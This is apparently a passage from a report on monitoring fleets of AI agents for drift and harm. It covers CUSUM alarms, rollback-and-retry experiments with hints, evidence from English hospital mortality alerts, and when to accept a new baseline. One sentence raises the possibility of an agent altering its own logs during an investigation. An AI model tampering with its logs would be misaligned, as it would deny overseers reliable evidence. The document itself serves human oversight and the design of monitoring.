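| Retrain on a schedule | 9, 14, 10 | 96, 132, 92 | 41.5, 45.0, 36.0 |
| Adapt constantly | 3, 6, 4 | 74, 110, 66 | 58.0, 64.0, 52.0 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7, 11, 8 | 98, 141, 84 | 18.7, 22.5, 16.8 |
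| Drift2Act | 0, 1, 0 | 62, 88, 58 | 24.6, 29.8, 21.2 |

On the tissue images, Drift2Act detected drift after 20 steps and the alarm-only system after 22, so nearly all of Drift2Act's gain came from what happened after detection.

The exact figures may be unreliable because they don't fit the paper's own definitions. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate is back within the limit. Drift2Act never exceeded the limit on the tissue images, so its recovery time there should be zero, but the paper reports 62 steps. The ranking of the methods is still plausible.

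The fleet could use the same decision rule, but not the same formula. With *δ* at 5%, certifying an error rate below 20% takes at least 173 labels with no errors. Certifying a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 would take over 18 million labels, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. The formula requires so many because it allows for the widest possible variation in results, but results vary very little when harm is rare.

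### Rolling back and trying again

People may be able to rescue a run once they know it has gone wrong. Dubey took 55 failed runs that fixed checks had flagged, returned each to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there. Each run got three attempts with each kind of hint.

| Hint after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
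| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The finding, with its values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The 16% is the share that a second try fixes by luck. Only the 45% result is clearly better than that after allowing for the number of hints tested. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%, and it broke no correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them. The more detailed hint, which included values, did no better overall than a general instruction, even though it contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases.

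Retrying works when the agent itself made the mistake. In another 25 runs with deliberately introduced faults, retries fixed four of the five changes of goal but no other kind of fault. When a tool was broken, the retry got the same broken result. Repair still helped with loops by ending them after 10 steps instead of 30.

The refund agents would probably misread the order form again unless somebody changed the form or their instructions. A rollback also restores only the agent's record of its work, not the $900 that left the account. A rerun might pay that amount a second time, so people should block or reverse the payments before any agent tries again.

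### Hospital mortality alerts

English hospitals have long investigated CUSUM alarms. Since 2007, Imperial College London has charted patient deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every acute hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). In the first eight months, one trust had six alerts. *Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts* (Aylin, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) reports that these alerts helped to trigger an inspection of Stafford Hospital, where the inspectors found "appalling" failures in emergency care.

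In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) counted 860 alerts up to October 2016 and examined what followed 204 of them. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, asked for an investigation in 154 cases. Trusts found care they could improve in 106 of the 154 (69%). In 38 (25%), they thought the failings might have affected what happened to patients. In another 22, they blamed only mistakes in how staff had coded the records.

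The 69% rate is weak evidence of high alarm precision because nobody read similar records at trusts without an alert, and reviewers who know about an alert tend to look for problems. Cecil and colleagues cite a study that found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled. Fleet operators can avoid this weakness with little extra review by adding to each batch a few flagged actions from similar agents that didn't trigger an alarm, without telling reviewers which are which. If reviewers find as much harm in those actions, the change that triggered the alarm probably isn't the cause.

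The inquiries were slow, with a median of 15 weeks between the chart crossing its threshold and the letter reaching the trust, and another 23 weeks before the regulator closed the case. Investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of a year, though a typical review covered only 24 patients, about as many cases as the fleet's reviewers would read for one alarm. Reading that many notes doesn't take a year, so most of the delay must have come from arranging the work and waiting for replies. An organisation can avoid much of that delay by naming in advance who reviews an alarm and who can suspend an agent.

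Trusts also changed their records after alerts. Aylin and colleagues found revised data after all 11 alerts about heart attacks and 17 of 19 about sepsis. The revisions slightly raised the average death rate relative to the expected rate, so they didn't make the trusts look better. But they show how easily evidence can change during an investigation. An agent with access to its own logs could change them too, which is a good reason to save a copy first.

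Deaths fell after hospital mortality alerts, but the alerts may not have been the reason. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, followed 172 alerts. The risk of death, relative to what was expected for those patients, rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert and was 61% lower nine months after it. They still found a 38% fall when they allowed no time for hospitals to respond. Letters about an alert typically went out three months after it, so they can't explain an immediate fall. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves and acted early.

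*Regression to the mean* could also explain much of the fall. An alarm is most likely at the end of a run of bad luck, and the next months will usually look better even if nobody acts. Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone could have produced 49 of the 255 alerts over the period, or 19%, and perhaps more if some trusts always have higher death rates than others.

Their averages are consistent with a large effect of this kind. The ratio of actual to expected deaths was 1.30 at the start of the year before the alert, rose to 1.89 in the last three months of that year, and fell back to 1.29 in the three months after the alert. It then drifted down to 1.06 over the rest of the two years. That later decline is harder to attribute to luck, although leaving out repeat alerts may have made the trend look better than it was. Some of the improvement may be real, but we can't tell from the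 study how much.

The fleet's operators can test a repair more directly than a hospital can, by running Tuesday afternoon's refund requests through both the old and the repaired agents in a test environment. Unusually difficult requests would then affect both equally.

### When to accept a new baseline

After the response, the detector's total resets to zero. The organisation then has to decide which baseline the detector should use from then on.

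| Situation | Baseline after the reset |
|---|---|
| Reviewers dismiss the alarm | The old one |
| Reviewers confirm harm and somebody repairs the fault | The old one, so that a new alarm can show that the repair failed |
| The organisation has planned the change, such as a new model version | A new one, after people have reviewed a sample of the new work |
| Alarms keep returning and reviews find no extra harm | A new one, after a larger sample |

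Keeping the old baseline after a dismissal protects against wrongly dismissing a real change. If the refund agents' flag rate really has risen to 3%, the detector will raise another alarm in about two hours, and reviewers will draw another sample. The test wrongly dismisses a bad change 5% of the time, but only 0.25% of the time twice in a row, if the errors are independent. If every dismissal reset the baseline, the detector would not raise a second alarm, and one bad change in 20 would become part of the baseline.

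Repeated alarms can also mean the old baseline no longer fits. In the English hospitals, trusts reported poor care after 52% of repeated alerts for the same condition, compared with 75% of single alerts, though there were only 27 repeated cases.

Accepting a new baseline requires stronger evidence than dismissing an alarm. Thirteen clean reviews are enough to dismiss an alarm, but they can't rule out a harm rate of 20% among flagged actions, which would mean 60 harmful actions a day if 300 are flagged. Cao's reset rule required about 2,700 reviewed predictions before new inputs counted as normal. For the refund agents, reviewing 100 flagged actions would use one day's alarm share and, if the harm rate were still 5%, would measure it to within about four percentage points.

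The number of harmful actions can rise even when the share of flagged actions that are harmful stays the same. If the agents' flags triple and 5% of them are still harmful, harmful actions also triple, from five a day to 15. The sequential test would usually dismiss that alarm, so somebody has to decide whether 15 a day is acceptable before the detector treats it as normal.

Automatic resets skip that decision. *A CUSUM approach to the detection of copy-number neutral loss of heterozygosity* (2017) describes a detector for altered stretches of DNA that, after each alarm, restarts from the estimated change and takes the new behaviour as its baseline. This suits DNA, where the aim is to map where each of two known states begins and ends. A detector that did this with agents would treat every harmful change as normal as soon as it had found it.

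The hospital system uses a safer method. Each year, Imperial College recalculates the expected death rates from the latest ten years of national data, because deaths in hospital have been falling for a long time. If one trust gets worse, the national baseline barely changes. The refund agents' new baseline could likewise come partly from other agents that do similar work without the new tool. This wouldn't help if a model update gave all the agents the same fault.
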